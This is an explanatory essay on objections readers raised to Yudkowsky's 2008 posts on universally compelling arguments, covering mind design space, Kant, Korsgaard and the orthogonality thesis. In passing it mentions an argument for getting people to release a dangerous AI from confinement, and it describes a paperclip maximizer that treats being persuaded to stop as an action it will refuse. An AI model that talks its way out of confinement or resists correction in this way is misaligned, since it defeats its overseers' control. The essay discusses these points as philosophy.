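# Commenter objections to Yudkowsky's 2008 Overcoming Bias posts on universally compelling arguments and metaethics

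## The 2008 posts and the readers who answered them

Metaethics is the study of what morality is, as opposed to which acts are right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaethics* opens with questions such as whether morality is more a matter of taste than of truth, whether there are moral facts, and where such facts would come from. Between June and August 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on artificial intelligence, published a long series of posts on these questions on the blog Overcoming Bias. On 26 June he argued that no argument could persuade every possible mind, and on 29 July he explained what he took the word "right" to mean. Readers, including a few trained philosophers, objected to both posts in the comments, and in August he devoted several more posts to answering them.

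### The blog and its comment threads

Overcoming Bias began in November 2006 as a group blog about how people might bring their beliefs closer to reality despite overconfidence, wishful thinking and similar faults. A few dozen people wrote for it, according to Overcoming Bias' *About* page, but Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson wrote most of the posts. A reader, nameandnature (2008), described it that October as the blog of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and said its purpose was self-help and social change. The institutional tie was loose, since the blog listed several organizations as supporters and warned that they did not necessarily endorse anything on it.

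Comments on a post appeared in order of arrival, without nested replies. Commenters had to address each other by name ("@Roko", "@Prase"), and a reply could be hard to find among the other comments. A thread usually contained several arguments at once, and the layout didn't show whether anyone had answered a given question.

The blog also limited comments, at least according to the rules as the Overcoming Bias page later stated them. Readers were to keep each comment under 500 words and to appear no more than about twice among the ten most recent comments. Post authors were exempt, so Yudkowsky could reply as often and at whatever length he liked, while a philosopher with a long objection had to shorten it.

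### Why a writer on Friendly AI turned to metaethics

Friendly AI is Yudkowsky's name for an artificial intelligence built to act well by human values. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), he tried to describe the design features that would make a machine of human or greater intelligence benevolent. Such a design needs a goal, and in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) he proposed humanity's "extrapolated volition", meaning what humanity would want after learning the facts and hearing all the arguments.

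In *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, posted on 26 June, Yudkowsky rejected two tempting ways to avoid specifying such a target. One is to find a single great moral principle and program only that. The other is to program no morality at all, on the theory that any sufficiently advanced mind must work out the true morality for itself. He thought the second mistake was much worse. If that theory were right, Friendly AI would hardly be a research problem, since a builder would only need to make the machine clever enough and wait.

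Copying people's existing moral beliefs into an AI will not make it Friendly, because people disagree and some of them must be wrong. Yudkowsky told his readers in August 2008 that moral disagreement, error and progress were the main motivations for his metaethics, and that Friendly AI would be simple in a world without them.

Yudkowsky had made the worse mistake himself as a teenager. The June post lists "Eliezer1996" among the people who hope that an AI "created perfectly free" will arrive at virtue of its own accord. He later recalled his reasoning. He had used his intelligence to put together his own code of ethics, and nobody could explain the Prisoner's Dilemma (a game in which two players each gain by betraying the other, though both would do better by cooperating) to a chimpanzee. He concluded that intelligence and ethics had to go together, and that a superintelligence would have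 to be supremely moral. One commenter said that "Eliezer1996" should have linked to an old question-and-answer page of Yudkowsky's on the meaning of life.

By 2008 he regarded this hope as the less severe form of the error. The more severe form belonged to people who had already settled on the One True Morality and expected every machine to follow it. His examples were the science fiction novelist John C. Wright and Marc Geddes, a regular participant in online AI debates. One reader replied that they could not see why the less severe version was less severe. Geddes answered by email rather than in the comments. On 1 September, in *The Super-Intelligence (SI) speaks*, Geddes (2008) imagined Yudkowsky being revived from cryonic suspension around 2100 and rebutted by a superintelligence.

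Some readers complained that the June post attacked a view nobody held. Yudkowsky's teenage beliefs are good evidence that at least one intelligent person had thought a superintelligence would find morality unaided. They are much weaker evidence that anyone had believed the far larger claim that some argument could move every mind physics allows.

### The posts

Yudkowsky announced the turn to ethics on 20 June 2008 in a post called "Heading Toward Morality". He then wrote faster than most readers could probably follow. He moved to a sister site, LessWrong, in early 2009, and its archive, which now holds copies of the posts, has fifty entries under his name for the forty-eight days from 24 June to 10 August. Some are about fiction or physics, but most bear on morality or on the theory of knowledge that he wanted in place first. The list below runs to 14 August and covers the posts that matter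 most for the objections, with dates and comment counts from the same archive.

| Date (2008) | Post | Comments | Matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 June | The Design Space of Minds-in-General | 85 | Warns against generalizing about all possible minds |
| 26 June | No Universally Compelling Arguments | 60 | Denies that any argument persuades every possible mind |
| 27 June | 2-Place and 1-Place Words | 38 | Words whose meaning includes, or leaves out, the person judging |
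| 29 June | What Would You Do Without Morality? | 186 | Asks readers how they would act if nothing were right or wrong |
| 5 July | Is Morality Preference? | 44 | A dialogue on whether morality is only what people want |
| 6 July | Is Morality Given? | 100 | A dialogue on whether morality exists apart from what people want |
| 29 July | The Meaning of Right | 156 | Yudkowsky's own account of "right" |
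| 8 August | Morality as Fixed Computation | 50 | Replies to a reader's attempt to summarize that account |
| 10 August | Moral Error and Moral Disagreement | 133 | Replies to the objection that the account leaves no room for disagreement |
| 12 August | Abstracted Idealized Dynamics | 25 | Tries again to explain what he meant by "computation" |
| 14 August | The Bedrock of Morality: Arbitrary? | 119 | Takes up the charge that his standard is arbitrary |

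The counts overstate the response Yudkowsky faced that summer, because readers kept commenting after the move to LessWrong. One commenter under the 26 June post discusses transformers, a kind of neural network that did not exist in 2008 and is now behind language models. But when MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] No Universally Compelling Arguments* put the post up for a fresh discussion, nobody commented.

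Because the posts built on one another, readers who objected early sometimes had to wait for an answer. *The Meaning of Right* names nine earlier posts as its background, and Yudkowsky warned at the top that he took no responsibility for the confusion of anyone who started there. When Roko Mijic applied the word "correct" to moral opinions on 26 June, Yudkowsky asked him to restate his point without the word and told him not to worry if he couldn't, since "it's coming up". The account of "right" appeared thirty-three days later. These delays make it hard to tell whether Yudkowsky had postponed some objections or forgotten them.

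### The readers

Most of the commenters were not philosophers. Many used a handle or gave no name. After someone complained about the number of anonymous commenters, one who went by "Unknown" assured the others in the June thread that only one person was using that name.

Two of the exceptions, Richard Chappell and Toby Ord, account for much of the later argument. Chappell was doing graduate work in philosophy at Princeton and is now an associate professor at the University of Miami. Yudkowsky introduced him to the other readers in August as "a pro". Ord was a moral philosopher at Oxford and had been arguing with Yudkowsky since before the summer. A reader commenting on *[SEQ RERUN] Heading Toward Morality* thought Yudkowsky had dismissed the idea of one great moral principle too hastily, and recalled that Ord had made a similar point under an earlier post, "Fake Utility Functions".

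Hanson's background is harder to classify. He taught economics at George Mason University and has a doctorate in social science, but the university's *Robin D. Hanson* page also lists master's degrees in physics and philosophy and nine years as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA. He wrote for the blog alongside Yudkowsky and was his most persistent opponent there. Later in 2008 the two debated at length how fast an artificial intelligence could improve itself. On morality they disagreed, among other things, about how far to trust people's reports of their own moral views.

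The other regulars came to the subject through computing and the prospect of intelligent machines. Mijic, who signed as Roko and had his own blog, described himself in the June thread as "a moral realist at heart". Michael Vassar became president of the Singularity Institute, which employed Yudkowsky, the following year. Phil Goetz had a background in computer science. Goetz and Vassar both thought that Yudkowsky used the word "mind" too broadly, applying it to almost any program instead of only those that can pursue goals in the real world.

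The June post named Richard Hollerith, with a question mark after his name, as a possible example of the mistake it described. He wrote back that he had spent more than twelve hours on a reply and was not going to submit it. He pointed out that writing these posts was part of Yudkowsky's job, while reading and answering them was not part of his own. He doubted that he could keep following the series. A reader's failure to object in these threads is therefore poor evidence that the reader was satisfied.

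The mixture of backgrounds affected the quality of the exchange in more than one way. Commenters often reinvented positions that have names in the philosophical literature, and they lost time because they used words like "arbitrary" and "optimal" in different senses. Yudkowsky did little to help, since he preferred his own vocabulary to the standard one. But the complaint about "mind" is a serious technical point that someone can make without training in ethics.

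### Four positions and one example

Philosophers have standard names for the views in this debate, and one example is enough to distinguish them. In it, a contract killer hears "murder is wrong", a sentence the commenters of 26 June kept returning to, and shrugs.

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or wants. A realist who accepts the sentence will hold that the killer is mistaken, as he might be about the boiling point of water, and would still be mistaken if everyone agreed with him. On the traditional account in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaethics*, the sentence is true because it corresponds to some fact about murder. That fact is hard to find. David Hume observed in the eighteenth century that however closely one examines a willful murder, one finds only passions, motives, volitions and thoughts, and no separate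 thing that is its wrongness.

The Kantian view, named for Immanuel Kant, locates the wrongness in the killer's reasoning rather than in the act. It holds that moral requirements bind every rational agent because they follow from rational agency itself. The killer makes plans and relies on other people to leave him alive to carry them out, so he cannot consistently will that everyone should kill for money. A machine or a Martian that reasoned the same way would make the same mistake. A later commenter read *No Universally Compelling Arguments* as an attack on this position.

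Moral relativism is the view that the truth of a moral claim depends on the standards of a person or group. "Murder is wrong" is then true by the standards of the killer's neighbors and may be false by those of his gang, and no further standard makes either group's standards the correct ones. Relativism explains where moral truths come from without leaving a mystery. The difficulty is that people seem able to criticize the standards themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes the worry that a convention gives someone a reason to obey only if the convention is itself just, reasonable or otherwise good, which looks like an appeal to something beyond convention.

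Error theory is the view that moral claims purport to state objective facts, and that there are no such facts. An error theorist agrees with the realist about what "Murder is wrong" means but thinks it is untrue, just as "a witch soured the milk" is untrue because there are no witches. "Murder is morally permissible" is untrue for the same reason, so the theory doesn't imply that murder is allowed. An error theorist can also still work on ethics. J. L. Mackie, the philosopher most closely associated with the position, attacked objective values in the first chapter of a 1977 book and, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, spent the rest of it developing a form of utilitarianism.

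Two older arguments bear on all four positions. Hume held that statements about what is the case never entail a statement about what ought to be; getting from "he is in pain" to "something bad is happening" requires the further premise that pain is bad. G. E. Moore added the open question argument in 1903. Suppose somebody proposes that "good" means "pleasant". A person who understands both words can still sensibly ask whether a pleasant thing is good, but not whether it is pleasant. Moore concluded that "good" cannot mean "pleasant" or name any other natural property. Many philosophers reply that he showed less than he thought, since one can also sensibly ask whether water is H2O, and it is. The reply matters for Yudkowsky because he wanted "right" to pick out something that a machine could in principle compute. His readers disagreed about whether that made him a realist or a relativist.

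## The argument that no argument persuades every possible mind

A universally compelling argument is one that every possible mind would accept on hearing it. In *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, Yudkowsky gave two reasons for thinking there are none. The first is that there are so many possible minds, and the second is that one could build a mind to reject any given argument. The first reason is much weaker, and most of the objections in the comments affect one reason more than the other.

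Neither reason is specifically about morality. Yudkowsky began with people who can't accept that a disagreement might persist even in principle, whether over "the sky is blue" or "murder is wrong". They fear that if some mind could never come to agree that the sky is blue, the claim is only someone's arbitrary opinion. He thought such minds are possible but the fear is misplaced.

### Counting minds

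"Mind design space" is the set of all minds that could physically exist, of which human minds are a small part. To estimate its size, Yudkowsky considered only minds whose specification takes a trillion bits or less. A trillion bits, each a 0 or 1, can form 2 to the trillionth power different strings, a number with about 300 billion digits.

A single exception makes a claim of the form "all minds do X" false, so by Yudkowsky's reckoning such a claim has 2 to the trillionth power chances to be false, while a claim of the form "some mind does X" has just as many chances to be true. "All minds accept this argument" is a claim about all minds, so it is very likely false. However convincing an argument may seem to people, there should be at least one possible mind that doesn't accept it. Yudkowsky wrote only that this reasoning "would seem to argue" for that conclusion.

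A later commenter applied the same reasoning to the numbers from one to a trillion. "All of these numbers are positive" has a trillion chances to be false, but it is true, and it would stay true if the range were extended to a trillion trillion, because no number above zero can be an exception. The commenter suggested that the definition of a mind might restrict the space of possible minds in a similar way, so that every mind has to accept certain arguments. The reasoning also fails for claims that at least one case exists, since "Some number from one to a trillion is both odd and even" has a trillion chances to be true but is false.

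Yudkowsky himself claims in his post that every mind is a lawful physical system with nothing inside it that stands apart from its workings. He evidently didn't think that 2 to the trillionth power chances of error counted against this generalization about minds.

Another commenter, puzzled by the notation, read "X" as testing whether a certain bit in a mind's specification is a 1, and asked whether philosophers of AI normally wrote this way. The counting works on that reading, since half of all strings have a 0 at any given place, but accepting an argument may be nothing like having a 1 at a particular place.

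When LessWrong readers revisited the argument in May 2013, one first suspected that it refuted itself, because "claims about all minds are nearly always false" looks like a claim about all minds. The objection failed because the sentence is about claims, not minds. The same reader then drew an analogy with prime numbers. Nearly every prime is odd, but someone who knows that the prime in question is 2 shouldn't conclude that it is probably odd, because the statistic is only a guide to a prime drawn at random. Similarly, a Kantian who thinks that some moral argument binds every mind hasn't drawn that argument at random, and claims to have a special reason for thinking it exceptional.

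Yudkowsky's defenders replied to this by supposing that each mind independently has some probability p of rejecting the argument. The probability that all N minds accept it is then (1 − p)^N, which shrinks toward zero as N grows. If N is 2 to the trillionth power, universal agreement is practically impossible even when p is one in a trillion trillion. One participant concluded that the exact probability didn't matter, as long as it wasn't zero or one.

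The dispute is over whether any possible mind could reject a given argument. Someone might think there is a 10 percent chance that something in the nature of minds forces all of them to accept it. That person should give universal acceptance at least a 10 percent chance, whether there are a thousand possible minds or 2 to the trillionth power of them. Adding more minds makes a dissenting mind nearly certain only if dissent is possible and the minds vary independently enough for each new one to add another chance of it.

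The number of possible minds shifts the burden of proof, as both sides more or less agreed in 2013. Nobody should assume that a large and varied population is unanimous without a reason. But if an opponent offers a reason, Yudkowsky needs his second argument to refute it by showing that a dissenting mind is possible.

### The little grey man

The second argument starts from physics. Any thought, including agreement, has to happen in some physical system. Yudkowsky imagined a mind with a transistor that outputs +3 volts when the mind assents to a persuasive argument. He then imagined an engineer building a very similar system with a tiny trapdoor under that transistor. At the right moment, a "little grey man" climbs out of the trapdoor and sets the output to −3 volts, so the second system hears the same argument and goes through the same steps but doesn't assent.

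Whatever a physical system does after hearing an argument, an engineer should be able to specify another system that does something else. For each argument, Yudkowsky needs only one system that rejects it, and it can be a different system each time. A single machine that rejected every argument would also be enough, but he doesn't need one.

This fills the gap in the counting argument. If an engineer could build even one mind that rejects a given argument, that argument isn't universally compelling, no matter how many other minds there are.

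For an argument to persuade the second system anyway, something would have to undo the grey man's work. Yudkowsky pictured a "little blue woman", whom nobody built into the system, climbing out of nowhere to strangle the grey man because the argument is so compelling. One commenter asked how the two figures differed, and whether an ordinary cause could bring out the blue woman every time. It could in a system whose designer included her, but a universally compelling argument would have to bring her out in every system, including those designed without her. In Yudkowsky's summary, "compulsion is not a property of arguments" but of the minds that process them.

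Yudkowsky concluded only that wherever people locate validity, rationality or objectivity, it can't be in an argument that compels all physically possible minds. An engineer could install a grey man at the transistor that registers agreement with "2 + 2 = 4", but nobody would conclude from this that arithmetic is a matter of taste. A moral realist can likewise accept Yudkowsky's conclusion and remain a realist, since on the realist view the contract killer is mistaken whether or not anyone could persuade him.

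### The ghost in the machine

Yudkowsky thought people resist this simple point because they imagine a ghost in the machine, with an irreducible core of reasonableness that any truly valid argument will convince. In this picture, a mind's program is only a set of suggestions, which the ghost reads and can overrule once it hears the right argument or works it out unaided.

Yudkowsky thought people imagine a computer rejecting its code because they treat programming as a kind of instruction. A servant can find orders unreasonable and refuse them because he already has a mind when they arrive, but a computer has only its code. As Yudkowsky put it, "The code is not given to the AI; the code is the AI". A designer can build a machine that reviews its own program and returns it to the programmers with objections, and he had considered this for Friendly AI. But the designer also builds the part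 that does the reviewing, which applies whatever standards the design gives it.

Yudkowsky complained that some philosophers imagine the same ghost when they call a line of reasoning arbitrary because it rests on an assumption that some possible mind might reject. Their standard seems to require an "ideal philosophy student of perfect emptiness", who begins with no assumptions and accepts only what follows from none. He replied that such a student couldn't reason at all, because removing everything a mind starts with leaves only a rock.

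This explanation is plausible, and Yudkowsky had held a version of the view himself as a teenager, but it isn't evidence against people who hold the view for other reasons. One later commenter said that the ghost and the empty student are only superficially similar. The commenter argued that the ghost comes from ordinary ideas about what a self is, while the student is an ideal of how people should reason, which can be worth having even if nobody could embody it. Another asked whether the ghost was a straw man. In the June thread, a commenter called Unknown expected that a machine could reason about ethics, and did not imagine a ghost in it. Unknown pointed out that the chess computer Deep Blue made moves its own programmers couldn't follow, and nobody thought it contained a ghost.

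Yudkowsky allowed that some sequences of argument might compel any neurologically intact human, and joked that he had one for persuading people to release a dangerous AI from confinement. He thought such an argument was "hardly the same thing" philosophically as one that compels every possible mind. One reader asked what the difference was. On Yudkowsky's account, human brains are built to much the same plan, so they may well respond to an argument in the same way, but this doesn't show how a differently built mind would respond.

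### What counts as a mind

The grey man succeeds only if the system he lives in is still a mind and differs from the original. Commenters denied this in some of the thread's most technical comments.

One commenter, apparently Michael Vassar (Phil Goetz later credited him with the complaint), imagined connecting a small voice-recognition device to an upload, a working copy of a person's mind running on a computer. Whenever someone asks "is the sky blue", the device resets the upload to the state it was once in after hearing "is the sky green". The upload will presumably answer no, so the combined system can't be brought to agree that the sky is blue. Vassar would call the upload a mind and the device external to it, but he wouldn't call the combination a mind.

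This is a good objection to the grey man as Yudkowsky described him. The grey man does nothing until the reasoning is over, and then he changes the result. Arguably the mind has already agreed by then, and he only misreports its conclusion. A later commenter made the more general point that Yudkowsky's premise concerns physical systems while his conclusion concerns minds, and that many physical systems that fail to respond to an argument aren't minds. That commenter also thought "universal" had only ever meant all rational minds, which is a separate and more famous objection.

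Yudkowsky could answer Vassar by supposing that the engineer changes more than one transistor, and alters the system's memories, expectations and plans until it acts in every way like something that disbelieves the argument. At some point it becomes silly to say that the system still contains a believer with a device attached.

The June post contains an example of such a mind, though Yudkowsky used it to make a different point. Someone draws four red balls and one white ball from a barrel and has to estimate the chance that the next ball is red. One reasoner uses Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one to the number of reds and two to the number of draws, and arrives at 5/7. Another could arrive at 2/7 by being certain from the start that the barrel held six red and six white balls and that nobody puts any back, since only two of the remaining seven would then be red. Both reasoners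 follow Bayes's rule, the standard rule for revising beliefs on new evidence, but they started with different beliefs about the barrel. The second reasoner is clearly a mind, and it reaches its answer without a trapdoor.

The barrel example yields a dissenter only where an argument depends on evidence or on a premise that a mind might not share. Another commenter noted that the same is true of classical logic, where "you can always deny the premises". But a mind that accepts the premises of a valid proof, and sees that it is valid, can't consistently reject the conclusion. To get a dissenter there, the engineer has to go back to something like the grey man. Most moral arguments include a moral premise, such as "pain is bad", which a mind can reject without inconsistency. Kantians think they have an argument that needs no such premise, and the barrel example doesn't count against it.

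The readers of 2013 ran into the same problem of definition. One of them said that a program that prints "3" regardless of its input is a mind that no argument can persuade. Someone replied that something that can't connect premises with conclusions isn't reasonably called a mind. Someone then observed that the line between minds and other things could fall anywhere between a tape recorder shouting "2 + 2 = 5" for eternity and the listener's own brain, and that where it falls determines which arguments, if any, are universally compelling. Yudkowsky's thesis is true but trivial if tape recorders count as minds, and it is just as trivial to call an argument universally compelling if only minds that accept it count.

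Goetz's narrower use of "mind", for programs that can pursue goals in the real world, draws a less arbitrary line. It excludes the tape recorder and the program that prints "3", but it may not exclude enough. An agent with one odd belief about the color of the sky could still find food, avoid accidents and hold down most jobs. Many grey men would pass Goetz's test, as long as they interfered only with conclusions that the agent could get wrong and still pursue its goals.

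One commenter doubted that the space of minds is nearly as full as Yudkowsky assumed. Leading AI experts once thought the best place to look for minds was among programs built from Boolean symbolic logic. That space is very large, and the commenter believed it contains no minds. If so, the space of minds as people imagine it may contain very few real ones.

Read literally, the example is wrong if digital minds are possible, because ordinary computers are made of Boolean logic gates. The commenter presumably meant programs that think by manipulating explicit logical statements. The suspicion is reasonable for those programs, though the comment offered no argument for it. Either way, the objection weakens the argument only slightly. Most trillion-bit strings surely don't specify a mind, but if only one in 2 to the 500-billionth power does, there are still 2 to the 500-billionth power minds.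 The construction is even less vulnerable to the objection, because it starts with an existing mind and makes a small change to it.

### Minds that someone might build

Goetz's second point, more relevant to real machines, was that the real world restricts minds and that these restrictions accumulate. A mind that has to look after itself, unsupervised by any other mind, is more restricted than one that doesn't. Such minds are restricted further if they evolve as a society or compete for resources. Goetz thought that, under all these restrictions, the minds of sufficiently intelligent AIs might vary less than human minds do. Another commenter, who had been writing much the same thing before seeing his comment, described survival and growth as forces that pull minds toward a few stable "ethical systems", and added that the result might not be good for humanity.

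Survival could restore some agreement. A robot that concludes from "the bridge is out" that it should drive on will end up in the river. Nearly all the machines that last will accept the ordinary rules for getting from evidence to action, so arguments that use only those rules will persuade nearly all of them. This gives Goetz something close to universally compelling arguments about bridges, but it is less clear whether it gives him any about murder.

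The builders' choices also restrict the range. One commenter remarked that even if mind design space is completely arbitrary, an AI's programmers won't choose from it arbitrarily, because they will build in assumptions and ways of arguing that they find acceptable. The commenter Prase had already pointed out a weakness in relying on this. People who can build an AI that calls murder wrong can also build one that is no less intelligent and calls murder permissible.

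Much later in the thread, a commenter applied the same idea to machine learning. The commenter accepted that the argument holds for all of mind design space but thought it might not hold for the machines people are trying to build, because an artificial general intelligence (a machine that can handle general tasks) will need an accurate, compressed model of the world. Such machines will tend to believe that the sky is blue if there is plenty of evidence for it, and they will also know what humans tend to value. The commenter didn't expect them to share those values, because a mind judges every argument by the values it already has. An argument that other values are better will therefore fail by the listener's standards. Values can change through reprogramming or social influence, but not through argument.

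The commenter's reason needs some qualification, since people do sometimes give up a value because it conflicts with one they hold more firmly. Still, the commenter is right that considering only buildable minds restores wide agreement about facts, because a machine with badly wrong beliefs about the world will work badly. The restriction doesn't do the same for goals, since a machine with strange goals may work very well.

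That last claim is called the orthogonality thesis. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* defines it as the claim that arbitrarily intelligent agents can exist with any kind of goal. The strong form adds that creating such an agent involves no difficulty beyond that of pursuing the goal itself. If an alien credibly offered a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip, people would have no special intellectual trouble working out how to make a lot of paperclips, and a machine that wanted paperclips for their own sake could work it out the same way. Like Yudkowsky's argument, the basic thesis is about which minds are possible, not which are likely.

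Later posts on LessWrong have made arguments similar to Goetz's appeal to competition. *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis* compares giving an AI a goal to balancing a pencil on its point. The pencil may stay up for a long time, but eventually a small disturbance knocks it over, and it won't stand up again by itself. Similarly, the post argues, an AI that stops wasting effort on paperclips will get better at existing than its rivals and will in time displace them.

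*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, posted in April 2026, is the most developed version. It cites Yudkowsky's June post as the standard objection to the idea that pure reason makes minds converge on morality, and it accepts that objection. It also grants that strange minds are possible and that intelligence doesn't bring human morality with it. But it denies that a machine that reflects on and improves itself would stay attached to a trivial goal left over from its training.

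Such loyalty would be a handicap, according to the post. A paperclip maximizer (an imagined machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible) would have to keep its idea of a paperclip fixed while its understanding of physics changed completely. It would also have to keep treating paperclips as an end in themselves after learning that it had acquired the goal by accident, and refuse improvements to its own motives. Rivals that valued intelligence for its own sake would have none of these constraints, so the post argues that competition would favor minds that pursue greater intelligence, an idea it takes from the writer Nick Land.

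The evidence for this is thin. The post relies mainly on an analogy with humans, whose evolved drives for status and exploration have somehow led to rockets and abstract mathematics, under a heading that calls human values "weak evidence". It lists observations that would count against its claim, such as increasingly capable models keeping their literal training targets as their understanding of the world changes, but it reports no experiments. A commenter replied that ants have been enormously successful without much intelligence, and that agents that need few resources and copy themselves quickly might outcompete clever ones. The post concedes that a single machine with a stupid goal might win before competition had time to work, and calls this the real crux.

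Even if the post is right, the surviving minds would resemble one another because they had outcompeted minds such as paperclip maximizers, not because an argument had persuaded those minds to change their goals. The survivors would also converge on the goal of more intelligence, which the post expressly distinguishes from human morality. So counting only the minds that people are likely to build makes the June thesis less secure as a claim about arguments in general, but it hardly affects the warning to people who expect a machine to pick up morality on its own.

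Yudkowsky doesn't seem to have answered any of these objections in the thread. The one comment there that is recognizably his replied to Roko Mijic, who had suggested letting an AI work out which humans are right about ethics. Yudkowsky asked what code would make that judgment, if no ghost would, and where the code would come from. This restated his diagnosis but didn't defend the count or the grey man. The later edited version of *No Universally Compelling Arguments* keeps both arguments almost word for word and adds no replies to commenters.

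## The reply that arguments need only move rational agents

One reader of *No Universally Compelling Arguments* was puzzled that Yudkowsky thought anyone had ever believed in such arguments. "Who in the world (not made of straw)" denies that irrational minds are possible, the reader asked, when people meet them every day? The reader thought the view worth criticizing was that some arguments would compel "any sufficiently rational mind". This reader may have been Richard Chappell, who argued similarly about evidence on his own blog that autumn, but nobody else in the thread identifies the commenter.

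The objection is compatible with Yudkowsky's example of a mind that rejects an argument because a little grey man under a transistor changes its output. Such a mind is possible, but a moral realist can call it irrational without conceding anything. The realist only has to worry about a mind that reasons well, understands a moral argument completely and still isn't moved by it.

### Whether anyone held the view he attacked

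Another commenter answered that few people, if any, would explicitly claim their arguments should convince absolutely anyone, but most argue as though theirs should. That is a fair observation about how people argue, but it doesn't show that any philosopher has defended the claim.

Richard Hollerith, whom the post names, also thought at first that Yudkowsky was attacking a straw man ("actually, two strawmen") and belaboring the obvious. He then decided that Yudkowsky might just be dividing up the subject differently. In the same comment he conceded that it is foolish to launch a self-improving AI in the expectation that it will work out morality afterwards, because its creators can't escape making a real moral choice. He added that he probably hadn't noticed this defect in Yudkowsky's old page on the meaning of life until he read the post.

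Another commenter, James Andrix, said he was "almost" in the position Yudkowsky described. He thought that any rational and sufficiently intelligent AI with no other goals would adopt his own Great Moral Principle, which was roughly that one should increase one's ability to think about morality. So Yudkowsky wasn't attacking a straw man, but Andrix's claim covered only rational machines with no other goals, which excludes a paperclip maximizer.

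Yudkowsky mocked people who dream of commands that "no sufficiently advanced mind can disobey", but his two arguments concern every physically possible mind, advanced or not. They refute a claim about advanced minds only if some of the minds that dissent are advanced, and the counting argument doesn't rule out that all of them are stupid or broken.

Later readers named Kant as a philosopher who had made the narrower claim. One wrote that Yudkowsky was "jousting with Immanuel Kant", who believed that everyone who could reason well enough would agree on a supreme moral law. This reader had no sympathy for Kant, whose rule that one should treat people as ends seemed to the reader either meaningless or a roundabout way of weighing everybody's desires equally, which is utilitarianism. Similarly, the commenter who held that "universal" had only ever meant all rational minds remarked that moral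 realism could still be false for other reasons.

### From acting on reasons to a law for everyone

Kant set out his argument in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). He began with what it means to act for a reason. A stone falls according to a law, but a rational being can act on its own idea of a law by adopting a principle, which Kant called a maxim, and following it. His best-known example is a man who needs money and adopts the maxim of borrowing it on a promise to repay, knowing that he never will.

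Most practical advice depends on what a person wants. "If you want the loan, promise to repay it" doesn't apply to someone who doesn't want the loan. Moral requirements are supposed to apply whatever a person wants. Kant asked what a requirement could contain if it didn't depend on anyone's particular aims. He found that only the form of a law was left, which is that it holds for everyone. He concluded that the single unconditional command, or categorical imperative, is to act only on maxims that one could also will to be laws for everyone.

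The borrower fails this test because he needs other people to keep a rule that he exempts himself from. If everyone in need made false promises, nobody would believe them, and he couldn't get a loan that way.

Kant gave the command more content in a second version. He thought that each person necessarily regards their own existence as an end in itself, and that every other rational being does so on the same grounds. He concluded that a rational agent must never treat any rational being, including itself, merely as a means. Kant meant this to apply to all rational beings and refused to base it on anything peculiar to human nature, so it also applies to a machine that reasons.

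Kant still had to explain why a rational agent must obey the moral law. In the last part of the *Groundwork*, he argued that anyone who deliberates has to regard their own will as free. He also argued that a free will can't take its law from outside, and that the categorical imperative is the only law it could give itself. On the usual reading, he soon lost confidence in this derivation. Three years later, in the *Critique of Practical Reason*, he called our consciousness of the moral law a "fact of reason" and stopped trying to derive the law from freedom.

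Christine Korsgaard, a contemporary Kantian, tried to repair the argument in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996). She starts with people's ability to step back from a desire and ask whether it gives them a reason to act. To answer, they need a principle, which comes from what Korsgaard calls a practical identity, a description under which they value themselves, such as parent, citizen or doctor. Being a doctor, for example, gives someone reasons to act. People can abandon any particular role, but they can't do without roles entirely, because then they would have no reasons to do anything. Korsgaard concludes that anyone who takes a role seriously already values something more basic, their own humanity, by which she means their nature as a creature that needs reasons to act.

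Korsgaard extends this to other people by arguing that reasons aren't private. Suppose a stranger is tormenting someone, and the victim asks how he would like it if somebody did that to him. Korsgaard thinks he can't carry on as before unless he hears the words as mere noise. He would think that someone tormenting him had a reason to stop, so he has to admit that he has one now.

A paperclip maximizer could accept much of this. It acts on a principle, and it can will that principle as a law for everyone, since it would want everyone to turn all available matter into paperclips. Unlike the borrower, it doesn't make an exception for itself, because it would agree to be melted down if its metal would yield more paperclips than it could make. Kant also held that nobody can will a world without mutual aid, because everyone sometimes needs help. But the maximizer needs help only with making paperclips,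 and its law already requires everyone to do that.

The maximizer can refuse the step from valuing something to valuing the one who values it. Korsgaard's doctor asks why being a doctor should matter and finds that the answer depends on the worth of the person who took up the role. The maximizer can answer that paperclips matter and that its own ability to choose is a useful means of making them. This view is bizarre but not obviously contradictory. If the maximizer doesn't have to value its own rational nature, Korsgaard's argument doesn't commit it to valuing anyone else's.

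Korsgaard could reply that a machine like this never really steps back from its goal to consider whether the goal gives it a reason. It would then be more like a tiger than a wicked person, and her argument wouldn't apply to it. That may be right, but it defends the theory by excluding the machine, which would be just as dangerous to the people living near it.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen raised the human version of the problem in a reply printed in the same book, using the example of an idealized Mafioso who lives by a code of strength and honor and feels bound by it in the way Korsgaard describes. On her account, he seems to have an obligation to do terrible things. Korsgaard accepted that he has an obligation of a kind, but argued that if he kept reflecting he would find a deeper obligation to give up the role. The contract killer who shrugs at "murder is wrong" is in the same position,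 and whether reflection would change his mind depends on the step that the maximizer refuses to take.

### Two senses of "rational"

One commenter in the June thread offered to replace "correctness" with "lack of Dutch-bookability". A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money however things turn out. For example, someone who thinks there is a 60 percent chance of rain and a 60 percent chance of no rain should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains, and 60 cents for one worth a dollar if it doesn't. Buying both costs $1.20 and always returns just a dollar. An agent is rational in the thin sense if its beliefs and choices are consistent with one another, and such an agent can't lose in this way, whatever its goals are.

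A paperclip maximizer can be perfectly rational in the thin sense, and a participant in a 2013 LessWrong discussion explained why argument needn't move it. Engineers with a method for working out which actions lead to which outcomes can use it to build an agent that pursues any outcome they like. If the agent maximizes paperclips and someone begs it to stop, it can treat being persuaded as one more action with consequences. Being persuaded would lead to fewer paperclips, so it won't be persuaded. If "sufficiently rational" only means consistent, the June reader's claim is interesting but probably false.

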